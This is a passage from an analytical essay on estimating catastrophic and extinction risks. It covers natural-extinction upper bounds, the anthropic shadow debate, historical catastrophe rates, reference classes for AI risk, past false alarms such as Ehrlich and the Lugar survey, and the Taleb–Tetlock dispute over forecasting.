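| The genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

"An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction" concludes that the annual probability of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below one in 14,000 and likely below one in 87,000, or about 0.7% and 0.1% a century. The survival record of the whole genus *Homo* suggests a limit of about 0.01% a century, but using it assumes that earlier human species faced much the same risk as ours.

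Other evidence is consistent with these limits. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite estimates that put the extinction rate for a mammal species at no more than about 1.8 per million years. The typical species of early human or close relative lasted between 600,000 and a million years. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years.

Supervolcanoes are the hardest case. By one estimate, eruptions that throw out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material happen once every 17,000 years. That is more often than the likely upper limit on the rate of human extinction from all causes, so most of these eruptions must be survivable. The largest eruption of the past two million years, at Toba in Sumatra 74,000 years ago, may have killed most people, but that theory is controversial. Archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa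 thrived before and after the eruption.

Both groups in the XPT estimated a 0.004% risk from natural causes other than disease, which fits this evidence well because it is below even the limit from the two-million-year record.

However, the limits apply only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen. They don't cover nuclear weapons, engineered viruses or AI, because none of these existed for the first 99.9% of human history. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues illustrate the difference with Kennedy's odds. If nuclear war had a one in three chance in 1962, and one nuclear war in a thousand would kill everyone, the risk of extinction that year was one in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious limit. Kennedy's odds were a guess and the one in a thousand is only an assumption, but the numbers don't have to be extreme to put a human-made risk well above the natural one.

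The limits can still help with dangers that are partly natural. Suppose someone claims that natural diseases now have a one in 1,000 chance each year of killing everyone. For this to be true, given the long record, modern conditions such as air travel must have raised the natural risk at least 14-fold, and perhaps 870-fold. Whoever makes this claim should be able to explain what caused the increase.

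Baum thinks this kind of interaction undermines the argument as applied to most natural risks. Nearly all of these disasters would affect people through their societies, which have changed enormously. A solar storm that hunter-gatherers would hardly have noticed could damage electricity grids that billions of people depend on. Civilisation has existed for only about 10,000 years, and today's global version for far less, so humanity's 300,000 years of survival provide little evidence about whether civilisation could collapse.

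Baum's objection is good about collapse but weaker about extinction. Modern societies may be more fragile than bands of hunter-gatherers, but people now live on every continent, store food and can build shelters. A disaster that wrecks the global economy would still have to kill all but a few thousand people to meet the XPT's definition of extinction. The long record therefore supports low estimates of the risk of natural extinction much better than low estimates of the risk of natural catastrophe.

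### Could observers have found anything else in their past?

Another objection to the argument from survival is that observers would find an unbroken record of survival whether the risk had been tiny or enormous, so it is unclear how the record can be evidence that the risk was tiny. The same objection exposed a gap in the safety case for particle colliders.

*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) repairs the collider argument by using the date of Earth's formation. If cosmic disasters often sterilised whole regions of space, nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early, before most regions had been sterilised. Earth formed late, about nine billion years after the Big Bang, which suggests that such disasters are rare.

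Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) extended the objection in *Anthropic Shadow* to disasters that only sometimes kill everyone. They call the histories that nobody could have survived to observe the *anthropic shadow*, and argue that past frequencies are misleadingly low because they leave these histories out.

Their main example is easiest to follow with a thousand imaginary planets. In each million years, a planet has a 50% chance of a huge eruption, and its inhabitants have a 10% chance of surviving one. On average 500 planets have an eruption, and people survive on 50 of them. People also survive on the 500 planets without one. Of the 550 planets that still have inhabitants, only 50 have an eruption in their past, or one in 11. The survivors see a frequency of 9% when the true chance is 50%, which is 5.5 times higher. If *P* is the true chance of an eruption and *Q* the chance of surviving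 one, the ratio is

(1 − *P* + *PQ*) / *Q*

As *Q* falls towards zero, the ratio grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in past frequencies for disasters that nobody could survive. They think the bias affects estimates for asteroids, supervolcanoes, exploding stars and extreme solar flares when those estimates rely on traces left on Earth. Astronomers can partly avoid it by counting asteroids through telescopes.

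Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how far this bias could weaken their limits by modelling how long a species takes to become able to study its own past. If extinction typically came after 1,000 years, a few lucky species might still develop science, but they would have done so unusually fast and would see only about 1,000 years of their own history. A record of 200,000 years would still be very surprising. In the simplest model, in which science can arise by chance at any time, the bias at most doubles the limits.

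The bias becomes severe only if science could hardly ever arise in less than about 200,000 years, because every species able to ask the question would then have a long past, however great the danger. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find it implausible that science would nearly always take that long, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools by 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

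Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that no correction is necessary, mainly because the planets example leaves out half of the evidence. Suppose that a planet's inhabitants find one eruption in the past 11 periods of a million years. They are deciding whether the chance of an eruption in each period is one in 11 or one in two, and they know that they have a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. These numbers are chosen to match the earlier example.

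| | If the chance is 1 in 11 | If the chance is 1 in 2 | Which chance it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving all 11 periods | 39% | 0.14% | 1 in 11, by 281 to 1 |
| Chance that survivors find exactly one eruption | 10% | 39% | 1 in 2, by 4 to 1 |
| Chance of surviving and finding exactly one eruption | 3.9% | 0.054% | 1 in 11, by 72 to 1 |

Ćirković and colleagues are right that, among survivors, a single eruption is more typical of the dangerous planet, as the second row shows. But survival was much more likely on the safe planet, and that outweighs it, so the evidence as a whole favours the chance of eruption that matches the observed frequency. The inhabitants would get the same odds of 72 to 1 by counting eruptions and ignoring survival, because the chance of surviving one eruption was 10% on either planet.

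Thomas argues that survivors can use the first row even though they could only have observed their own survival. Imagine a Martian who has watched Earth from safety. The Martian could have seen humanity die out and didn't, so it can clearly treat humanity's survival as evidence that eruptions are rare. A human who knows the same facts about Earth's history should reach the same conclusion, because the only extra thing the human knows is that they are the human and not the Martian, which has no bearing on how often volcanoes erupt.

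Thomas admits that the full argument depends on disputed questions about how people should reason from their own existence, such as whether existing is a reason to believe in worlds that contain more people. Still, the Martian example is hard to answer, because a defender of the anthropic shadow has to explain why two observers with the same information about a volcano should disagree about how often it erupts.

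The dispute makes little practical difference. For disasters that sterilise planets, Tegmark and Bostrom's method implies a typical gap of at least 2.5 billion years, and Thomas gets 4.5 billion from survival alone. For human extinction from natural causes, the two sides' estimates differ by at most a factor of two unless science almost always takes a very long time to appear. The dispute hardly affects the evidence from 81 years without nuclear use, because many people would probably survive a nuclear war and could count it.

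### Catastrophes that have happened

Catastrophes short of extinction leave survivors to record them, so a forecaster can calculate an ordinary base rate. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt divided the death tolls in Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour by the world population of the time. He found seventeen events that killed at least 1% of humanity in less than a decade: eight famines, five wars and four epidemics. Eleven of them have happened since 1500, a rate of about 2% a year.

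Steinhardt estimates a rate of 0.2% a year for events that kill 10% of humanity, based on a trend rather than a direct count. Among events that killed at least 1%, frequency was roughly inversely proportional to the share of people killed, so an event ten times as deadly should happen a tenth as often.

At 0.2% a year, the chance of at least one such event between the XPT in 2022 and the year 2100 is about 14%. In the XPT, the median superforecaster put the chance of a catastrophe this size at 9%, and the median expert put it at 20%. The comparison is rough because the XPT counted deaths within five years and Steinhardt counted deaths within ten. Neither group was far from the historical rate. The experts could defend their higher estimate by pointing to new weapons and AI, and the superforecasters could defend their lower one by pointing to the calm since about 1950. Steinhardt's broader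 count, which includes events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity, lists nine famines and five major wars in the first half of the twentieth century but only one of each in the second.

It is hard to tell how much of the recent fall in famines and wars will last. Better farming and food storage probably explain the fall in famines, and Steinhardt hopes this improvement is permanent. The fall in wars may have depended on American dominance, which could end. The older figures are also less reliable, because historians know far more about recent disasters than about early ones. The apparent rate of catastrophes jumps in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, even for famines, which better technology should have made rarer.

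The base rate implies a 5% chance of a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity in the next 25 years, and Steinhardt adds ten percentage points for AI. Most new technologies have caused no catastrophe on this scale, which supports a low estimate. But Steinhardt found that self-replicating organisms, such as germs, and coordinated groups of people, such as armies, caused many past disasters, and AI systems can copy themselves and may be able to coordinate. Comparing inventions with the causes of past disasters is a sensible way to decide which ones deserve attention. It doesn't explain why Steinhardt should add ten points rather than one or thirty, so two-thirds of the final 15% estimate is a personal judgement.

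### Which past cases resemble AI?

A base rate is only as good as its reference class, and people who forecast the effects of AI can't agree on one. In their Normal Tech essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no reference class is suitable for estimating the risk of extinction caused by AI. They concede that there is never a single correct class, even for ordinary events. An insurer can group drivers by city or by age, and the choice might change the estimated risk of an accident by 20%, but the estimate is still good enough to set a price. A Greek exit from the euro was harder to classify, but Tetlock suggested comparing it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency.

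Narayanan and Kapoor think AI is much further from any precedent. Forecasters have compared it with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. They argue that none of these provides any evidence about whether people will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it, the main things forecasters are unsure about.

Freitas-Groff uses several reference classes in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, while accepting that each is an imperfect comparison. The estimates are meant as starting points, which a forecaster then adjusts for whatever else is known about AI. The table shows what some of the classes imply over 50 years.

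| Reference class | What the percentage measures | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | Share of other species that die out | 0–67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Chance that such an invention causes human extinction | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Almost 0–58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Chance of killing eight billion people | 0–0.1% | 0.07% |
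| Other supposed extinction threats | Chance of human extinction | 0–0.06% | 0.005% |

The highest average is more than a thousand times the lowest. Freitas-Groff combines the classes in different ways and gets probabilities from one in 10,000 to one in six for extinction caused by AI by 2070. The XPT medians for 2100, 0.38% and 3%, both fall within that range, so these base rates can't show which group was closer.

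The choices within each class affect the estimate almost as much as the choice of class. No invention has caused human extinction, so the second row is also a record of zero events, and Freitas-Groff uses the Jeffreys prior for it. The ends of its range imply about seven broad categories of threatening invention or about 80 separate inventions. The chance that the next one causes extinction is 6.3% with seven and 0.6% with 80. If Freitas-Groff had treated all values of that chance as equally likely beforehand, the figures would have been about 11% and 1.2%. The same record therefore supports estimates that differ by a factor of almost twenty, depending on how someone groups the inventions and which standard prior they choose.

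The row about intelligent species includes real extinctions, but most come from a single case. Steinhardt reports that about 34% of mammal species died out between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, compared with about 4% expected at the normal rate. Humans were probably the main cause in many places, with a changing climate adding to the losses. Most new predators don't drive their prey extinct, because the prey adapt or the predators starve as food runs short. But humans could eat many other things, hunted in groups and used tools, so their population didn't collapse as mammoths disappeared.

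The concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study started from this example. It shows that a more capable species can destroy others without intending to. But people design and test AI systems and decide whether to release them, while mammoths had no such control over humans. That difference will seem most important to someone who expects people to keep control of AI, but someone who expects them to lose it will still think the comparison fits well. People often disagree about which reference class to use because they already disagree about the question it was supposed to settle.

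Critics call this "reference-class tennis", in which each side answers the other's comparison with one it prefers. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. This is a fair defence of using base rates to understand a disagreement. The classes also give some support to moderate views, since most imply a probability of extinction well below 50%, and several imply one far above one in a million.

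A sceptic who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that no reference class fits AI can't also cite 300,000 years of human survival, or the list of inventions that turned out to be harmless, as evidence that AI is safe. Nor can that sceptic call a high risk estimate suspicious for departing from the base rate, because without a reference class there is no base rate.

### From small disasters to large ones

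Forecasters can sometimes estimate the likelihood of a large disaster that has never happened by extrapolating from smaller ones. Asteroids are the best case, because the thousands of small impacts on record show roughly how frequency falls with size. Asteroids at least one kilometre across strike about every 500,000 years, and those at least five kilometres across about every six million. Large and small asteroids follow the same laws of motion, and telescope observations provide a separate check on estimates from craters. Scientists can also use data from nuclear weapons tests to work out how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide.

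Even here the calculation covers only the asteroid, not how people would respond to it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues mention that a government might mistake a small impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate. The blogger titotal writes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that nobody has data on whether people would manage to deflect a large asteroid.

Deaths from wars, terrorism and epidemics are much harder to extrapolate because they have *fat tails*. The chance of an event falls slowly as its size increases, so a single disaster can kill more people than all the smaller ones on record combined. A common model is the *power law*, in which the chance of at least *x* deaths is proportional to 1/*x*^*a*. The exponent *a* sets how fast the chance falls, and a small error in it leads to a huge error in the estimated chance of events far larger than those on record.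 Eight billion deaths is eight million times as many as a thousand, so an attack that kills everyone is eight million times rarer than one that kills at least a thousand people if *a* is 1, and 64 trillion times rarer if *a* is 2.

titotal tried this with a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over about 50 years, whose death tolls closely followed a power law. Extending the line to the whole human population gave a three in a billion chance that a terrorist attack would cause extinction in the next 50 years. titotal advises readers not to take this seriously. The data cover attacks that killed up to a few thousand people, so the line has to continue for another seven orders of magnitude. If it curved down very slightly, the answer would be at least a thousand times lower. The exponent also changed over the 50 years, varying between 1.5 and 3. And the line describes attacks with the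 weapons of the past, so it can't allow for a terrorist with an engineered virus.

Extrapolating from past epidemics probably overstates the chance that a natural one would kill everybody. Steinhardt notes that diseases rarely wipe out a species, because a germ that kills too many of its hosts has nowhere left to spread. The exceptions tend to be germs that survive for a long time outside the body or live harmlessly in another species. A person who designed a virus could try to get round these limits, and records of natural epidemics would not show how likely that was to succeed.

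Steinhardt's line gives a 2% chance per year of an event that kills 1% of humanity and a 0.2% chance of one that kills 10%. Extending it to 100% would give 0.02% a year, or one in 5,000, which is twenty times the upper bound from 300,000 years of human survival. Unless the centuries since 1500 have been far more dangerous than those before, the actual probability must drop below the line somewhere between 10% and 100%. Past disasters don't show where, because none in recorded history has come close to killing everyone.

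## Do past false alarms show that catastrophe warnings are exaggerated?

A forecaster with no useful record of disasters can still check how often past warnings came true. People have predicted famine, nuclear war and the end of the world many times, and most of these predictions failed, so perhaps a new one should be given little weight. Pinker argues along these lines, placing today's scientists in a tradition of failed prophecy that goes back to the Hebrew Bible. The argument can apply to a technology that doesn't exist yet, because it depends on how reliable the people giving the warning are.

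### Snow and Ehrlich

In 1960 the British novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow argued in *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science* that without an agreement to stop nuclear tests, China and several other states would have the bomb within six years. If that happened, he said, it was a certainty that "within, at the most, ten years, some of those bombs are going off."

China did test a bomb in 1964, but by 1970 no nuclear weapon had exploded except in tests. Snow could have replied that the prediction was conditional, and that in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban all tests except underground ones. This defence is weak because underground testing continued and the arsenals kept growing. Snow had reasoned that if enough states made enough bombs, some would explode through accident, folly or madness. Any constant yearly risk does make an explosion nearly certain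 eventually, but Snow had no figure for that risk, and so had no reason to say ten years rather than a hundred.

In 1968, the Stanford University biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted mass starvation in *The Population Bomb*. The first edition said that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, and later editions changed the date (Cambridge University Press, 2017). The revised edition said this would happen in the 1970s and 1980s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now" (Ehrlich, 1968). According to Retro Report, Ehrlich later forecast 65 million deaths from hunger in the United States alone.

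Paul Ehrlich's 1968 book *The Population Bomb* predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve, but famines since then have killed millions. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Real Population Bomb* reports that food production per person rose 26.5% in the 40 years after Ehrlich's book appeared. The institute campaigns against regulation, but nobody disputes that the predicted starvation never came. Ehrlich also can't claim that his warning prevented it, because he wrote that no programme could.

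### The Lugar survey

Snow and Ehrlich each gave only their own view, but *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reports estimates from many specialists. In late 2004 and early 2005, Richard Lugar, who chaired the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 specialists in security and weapons proliferation, and 85 replied. They estimated the chance of four kinds of attack somewhere in the world.

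| Kind of attack | Median, 5 years | Median, 10 years | Average, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 10% | 20% | 29.2% |
| Major biological attack by terrorists | 10% | 20% | 32.6% |
| Major chemical attack by terrorists | 15% | 15% | 30.5% |
| Radioactive "dirty bomb" in a city | 25% | 40% | 39.8% |

Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, found that none of these attacks had happened, and call the experts' predictions poor. That is fair to the four people who said a nuclear attack within ten years was 100% certain, but harsh on the group, whose estimates made a decade without an attack only mildly surprising. If the four risks were independent, the median ten-year estimates would imply a 33% chance of no attack, and the averages 20%. But the risks are not independent, as Lugar points out. If the same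 conditions make several kinds of attack more likely, a decade with none is also more likely than these figures suggest.

The experts did much worse when asked how many more countries would get nuclear weapons. Their median forecast was four within ten years and six within twenty. By 2025 only North Korea had tested a first bomb. Of the 63 people who answered the twenty-year question, only three had predicted fewer than two new nuclear states, so at least 60 of them guessed too high.

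Other writers exaggerated the results further. In an appendix to the 2024 study, Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024) list 119 documents that cite the survey. One news headline gave a 70% chance of a nuclear terrorist act within ten years, but that figure was Lugar's upper estimate for all four kinds of attack together. An academic paper treated the estimates as the risk of attacks on the United States, although the question about nuclear attack covered the whole world. Lugar had cautioned that the survey was not a scientific poll, yet 105 of the 119 documents used the results without rejecting them or the method. Anyone counting false alarms therefore needs to check the original forecast, because people may remember a forecast that no expert made.

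### Y2K

The Y2K bug is harder to classify. Early programmers saved memory by storing only the last two digits of the year, so people feared that on 1 January 2000 computers would read the year as 1900 and fail. According to Pinker, people predicted that water pumps would stop, planes would crash and nuclear reactors would melt down, and the world spent about $100 billion on repairs. Very little happened when the date changed.

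Pinker says the programmers who prepared for Y2K took credit for the lack of problems, like someone who sells elephant repellent and points out that there are no elephants around. He says many countries and small businesses made no preparations and had no problems either.

This is the right kind of evidence because the unprepared serve as a control group, but the comparison is imperfect. Countries that did little often depended less on computers, and they benefited when software companies repaired products sold worldwide. Some systems did fail. For example, a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated pregnant women's ages and gave more than 150 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

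The lack of major computer failures at the start of 2000 is good evidence against the most frightening Y2K predictions, since some of them should have come true among those who hadn't prepared. It is much weaker evidence of how many smaller faults the repairs prevented, or how much of the $100 billion was wasted.

### Warnings that came true and risks that people underestimated

In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which the World Health Organization and the World Bank had set up, warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. Covid-19 appeared about three months later. The World Health Organization estimates that it caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021.

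Experts had given similar warnings before. In 2005 David Nabarro, who was coordinating the United Nations' response to bird flu, said the next flu pandemic could kill between 5 million and 150 million people. The next one came in 2009 and killed between 150,000 and 575,000 in its first year. The 2005 and 2019 warnings were about much the same danger and neither gave a date, yet a sceptic can list the first as a false alarm and someone who trusts experts can list the second as a success.

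The Space Shuttle is a better test, because people inside NASA gave very different estimates of the risk and the shuttle then flew many times. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the shuttle Challenger, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight at about 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 270 years and expected to lose only one.

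NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The chance of exactly two losses was about 24% if the engineers' estimate was right, and less than one in a million if the managers' was. This comparison is biased towards the engineers' estimate because Feynman collected both estimates after the first loss. But exactly one loss in the 110 flights after Challenger, which is what happened, was still more than 300 times as likely under the engineers' estimate as under the managers'.

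People also fail to foresee some disasters. Gardner and Tetlock looked at the three biggest events of early 2011: the Arab uprisings, the Japanese earthquake and tsunami, and the killing of Osama bin Laden. They knew of nobody whose forecasts for the year had predicted even one. The earthquake did so much damage partly because nobody had expected one that strong in that place. A list of warnings, whether false alarms or successes, leaves out disasters that nobody warned about, so we can't use it to measure how often people overlook a danger.

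### Why lists of cases prove little

The examples so far can't show how often warnings fail, because people remember and repeat these warnings for how they turned out, and they rarely retell modest warnings about minor problems. To find the failure rate, someone would have to collect every warning of a given kind before knowing the outcomes.

Many lists also count a warning as false whenever the disaster doesn't happen. Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog on nuclear weapons, reviewed the Lugar survey after four quiet years and concluded that 2010 would have to be gruesome for the five-year estimates to be valid. But if the four risks were independent, the five-year medians implied a 52% chance of no attacks at all, so that was the most likely result even if the experts were right. Similarly, if ten independent dangers each have a 10% chance of causing a disaster, we should expect about one disaster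 on average, but there is more than a one-in-three chance of none.

A further problem is that a warning can look like a false alarm because people acted on it, which makes Jonas's prophet impossible to score. Pinker counts the hole in the ozone layer among the global problems that the world has dealt with. Scientists warned about it and governments restricted the chemicals responsible, so the fact that the worst never came does not make the warning false. The effect of prevention is less clear for nuclear terrorism. By 2005, the programme that Lugar created with Senator Sam Nunn had helped to destroy 6,624 former Soviet warheads and to remove all nuclear weapons from Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. That may have prevented an attack, but nobody can say whether anyone would otherwise have obtained one of those weapons and used it.

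A list of past extinction warnings can contain only false alarms, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. The fact that they were all wrong is therefore weaker evidence that such warnings are exaggerated than it seems. It is still some evidence, for the same reason that humanity's long survival is some evidence that the risk is low. This limitation doesn't apply to Ehrlich's famine or the attacks in the Lugar survey, since plenty of people would have survived to record them.

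### How much should a poor record count?

Suppose a group of experts says that a new danger has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. A reader thinks the group is equally likely to be accurate or to exaggerate every risk tenfold. With no track record to check, the reader should estimate the risk at 5.5%, the average of 10% and 1%.

Now suppose the group has already given ten such warnings, about ten unrelated dangers, and none came true. The chance of that is 0.9^10, or 35%, if the group is accurate, and 0.99^10, or 90%, if it exaggerates. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the group is accurate falls from 50% to

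0.35 / (0.35 + 0.90) = 28%

The reader's estimate for the new danger becomes 0.28 × 10% + 0.72 × 1%, or about 3.5%. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of false alarms, and for a group that always says 90%.

| Earlier warnings, all false alarms | Reader's estimate if the group always says 10% | Reader's estimate if the group always says 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% | 49.5% |
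| 2 | 5.1% | 10% |
| 10 | 3.5% | 9% |
| 50 | 1.1% | 9% |

Two false alarms are enough to discredit people who claim near certainty, as Snow and Ehrlich did. If people give a 10% chance each time, ten false alarms lower the reader's estimate by only about a third. The estimates in the table can't fall below a tenth of what the group says, because the reader considered no exaggeration worse than tenfold. A reader who allowed for a hundredfold exaggeration could reach a lower estimate, but only after many more false alarms.

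Booker and colleagues did a similar calculation with the Lugar survey. They used the distribution of the experts' answers as the starting belief about the chance of a nuclear attack in ten years, then updated it to reflect that no attack had happened. The average fell from 29.2% to 23.2%. They offer this only as an illustration, because they don't trust the survey enough to base conclusions on it, but it shows how little one decade without an attack should change a moderate estimate.

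False alarms are harder to count than the table suggests. A thousand people's warnings about Y2K should count as one false alarm, because they were all about the same bug. Past false alarms are also only relevant to a new warning if they came from similar people. Pinker mentions the preacher Jerry Falwell, who thought God might use Y2K to humble the United States. Falwell's error gives us little reason to doubt a virologist, though it is a reason to doubt other preachers who predict divine punishment.

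Unlike lists of famous cases, Bright Line Watch's data are close to a complete sample. Over several years, its researchers asked political scientists how likely specific threats to American democracy were, such as election violence that kills more than ten people. Across all 69 harmful events with clear outcomes, the experts' average probability was 45%, and 22% of the events happened.

Events that the experts considered more likely still happened more often. Only one of the 40 events to which the median expert gave less than a 50% chance happened, compared with 13 of the 16 given more than 75%. When individual experts gave probabilities below 10%, those probabilities averaged 5%, and the events happened 3% of the time. These warnings were exaggerated by a factor of about two, which is a reason to lower such estimates but not to dismiss them. However, the sample comes from one country in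 an unusual period and provides no evidence about risks of one in a thousand.

### Do experts exaggerate the dangers they study?

Experts have a motive to exaggerate. The journalist Carl Bialik, whom Baxter and colleagues quote, wrote in 2005 that a greater risk makes arms experts' knowledge more valuable and brings them prominence and even funding. Politicians who commission surveys to draw attention to a problem may also want alarming results. The Lugar survey was meant to raise awareness, and 79% of its experts thought their own country spent too little on preventing proliferation, while none thought it spent too much. But people who sincerely believed the threat was serious would have given the same answers.

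A dramatic prediction that fails may also do its author very little harm. Ehrlich's book sold more than three million copies, according to *False Prophets of Doom*, an essay published after his death in March 2026.

Some experts, however, gain from making a risk look small. NASA's managers knew the shuttle programme well, but they benefited if Congress and the public thought it was safe. Their estimate of the risk was about a thousand times too low. Experts whose careers depend on running a technology have different incentives from those whose careers depend on warning about it, so it helps to know which kind of expert made an estimate before adjusting it.

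Selection is harder to correct for than incentives. People who fear a danger are more likely to spend a career on it, and those who decide it is trivial tend to leave the field. A survey of the remaining specialists will therefore find more worry than a survey of everyone who has looked into the subject. Lugar's sample was also selected in other ways, because the senator and his staff chose experts they already knew, and 47 of the 132 didn't reply. Selection can explain why specialists worry more than outsiders, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, because people may also become worried by learning more.

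In most of the available comparisons, experts overestimated the dangers in their own field by less than outsiders did. We would expect the opposite if experts generally exaggerated those dangers. Tetlock's proliferation experts and Bright Line Watch's specialists in American politics both exaggerated less than people who knew the subject less well. The most pessimistic forecasts about American democracy came from people in minor subfields of political science or outside the discipline.

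Specialists also disagree with each other, and later events can sometimes favour one estimate over another. In 2007 Richard Garwin, a physicist who had helped to design the first hydrogen bomb, put the chance of a nuclear explosion in the next year at 20%. Arms Control Wonk (2007) objected that this would mean a chance of nearly 90% over ten years, and suggested a figure about ten times lower. Garwin was speaking only about the next year. But if the danger had stayed at 20% a year, the chance of no explosion in the following 19 years would have been 1.4%, compared with 68% at 2% a year. The quiet years therefore favour the lower figure by almost 50 to 1. Like the longer quiet since Nagasaki, they can't show whether 2% was itself too high.

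The exaggeration found in past warnings is too small to settle the disagreement in the XPT. Bright Line Watch's results might suggest halving the domain experts' 3% estimate for extinction from AI by 2100, but 1.5% is still about four times the superforecasters' 0.38%.

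## How should decisions be made when the probabilities are disputed?

Governments have to decide how much to spend on preventing catastrophes while forecasters still disagree about how likely they are. They could rely on the forecasters with the best records, or they could stop asking for probabilities and protect people against the worst outcomes whatever the odds. Tetlock has spent a career improving the first method. Nassim Nicholas Taleb is the best-known advocate of something close to the second. He is a former options trader who popularised the term "black swan" for an unforeseen event with enormous effects. Tetlock and Taleb tried to write a paper together in 2013.

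### Taleb and Tetlock

In *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, Taleb and Tetlock (2013) distinguish yes-or-no predictions, or "binaries", from exposures to gains or losses of any size. A candidate either wins an election or doesn't, but a war can kill a thousand people or a hundred million. Their example, in a passage reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, is the First World War. A few people foresaw a war among Europe's great powers, but almost nobody expected it to kill twenty million. A forecaster who had given such a war a 95% chance would have earned an excellent Brier score without knowing what to prepare for.

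Taleb and Tetlock never finished the paper they were writing together. According to a 2022 report on existential risk by Karger, Tetlock and colleagues, the collaboration collapsed partly over "anti-fragility", Taleb's idea of making institutions able to withstand shocks that nobody can predict. Tetlock didn't think this could replace estimating probabilities. Protecting everything against every shock costs too much, so someone has to choose what to protect first, and that requires some idea of which shocks are likely.

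The dispute became hostile during the Covid-19 pandemic. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) argued that nobody should predict a pandemic's toll with a single number. When a distribution has very fat tails, an average is unreliable even with an enormous amount of data. For example, if a fifth of the cases account for four-fifths of the total, an average of 100 trillion observations is about as reliable as an average of 30 from a bell curve.

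They preferred extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that estimates how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. The Dutch use it to design dykes. They called superforecasting a "masquerade" and wrote that using tournaments to assess extremes "violates elementary probability theory". For dangers that can spread and threaten everyone, they reversed the burden of proof, demanding "evidence of no harm" instead of evidence of harm. On this view, uncertainty is a reason for caution, just as a passenger who doubts the pilot's skill should get off the plane while that is still possible.

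In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock and colleagues replied that they had never designed their tournaments to assess extremes, since IARPA had wanted better answers to questions about the near future. They compared Taleb's side to someone who dismisses a 30% improvement in eyesight because people still can't spot predators miles away. They also pointed out that when Tetlock's earlier research used the same kind of scoring to show that experts predicted badly, Taleb had praised it.

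Tetlock's side conceded that the benefit of its methods probably falls towards zero as events become rarer, but argued that precaution has a weakness too. Taleb and his co-authors admit that people make "frivolous risk claims", and they limit their strict rule to systemic dangers that multiply, as infections do. That limit identifies the kinds of danger that deserve caution, but not which claims about them to believe. Unless someone judges how likely the claims are to be true, any vocal group with a frightening one could block a technology, such as genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider.

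Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, gave no ground. Tetlock's side had called the two approaches complementary and cited the 2013 paper in support. Taleb's understanding was that the paper said "the exact opposite". The main argument of the rejoinder is mathematical, and Taleb had developed it earlier in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2019). Suppose a tournament asks whether a war will kill more than *K* people. The expected number of deaths from wars above that threshold is

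*K* × P(more than *K* deaths) + the sum of P(more than *x* deaths) over every *x* above *K*

The tournament question provides only the first term, and the second term can be much larger if the tail is fat. The table shows this for a war with a 10% chance of killing more than a million people. Above a million, its death toll follows a power law with exponent *a*, up to a maximum of eight billion.

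| Exponent *a* | Average deaths if the war kills more than a million | Expected deaths, given the 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 million | 200,000 |
| 1 | 10 million | 1 million |
| 0.5 | 178 million | 18 million |

The right answer to the tournament question is 10% in every row, but the expected toll is about ninety times as large in the last row as in the first. Taleb and colleagues estimate that the exponent is below 1 for both pandemics and wars.

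They are right that a good record on yes-or-no questions doesn't show that someone can estimate expected losses, but the second term is made up of yes-or-no probabilities. Organisers could ask how likely deaths are to exceed a million, ten million, a hundred million and so on, and add up the answers. Tetlock and colleagues agree that extremes call for forecasts of the whole range of outcomes. However, in the last row about two-thirds of the expected toll depends on the answers for thresholds above a billion, which nobody can check.

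Extinction doesn't vary in size, so a forecast of it is a yes-or-no prediction and this objection doesn't apply. But nobody can score forecasts of such rare events. Taleb and colleagues also don't explain in the rejoinder how to recognise a frivolous fear. Asking for a mechanism and a calculation rules out some, but someone still has to judge how likely the remaining dangers are.

### Hits and false alarms

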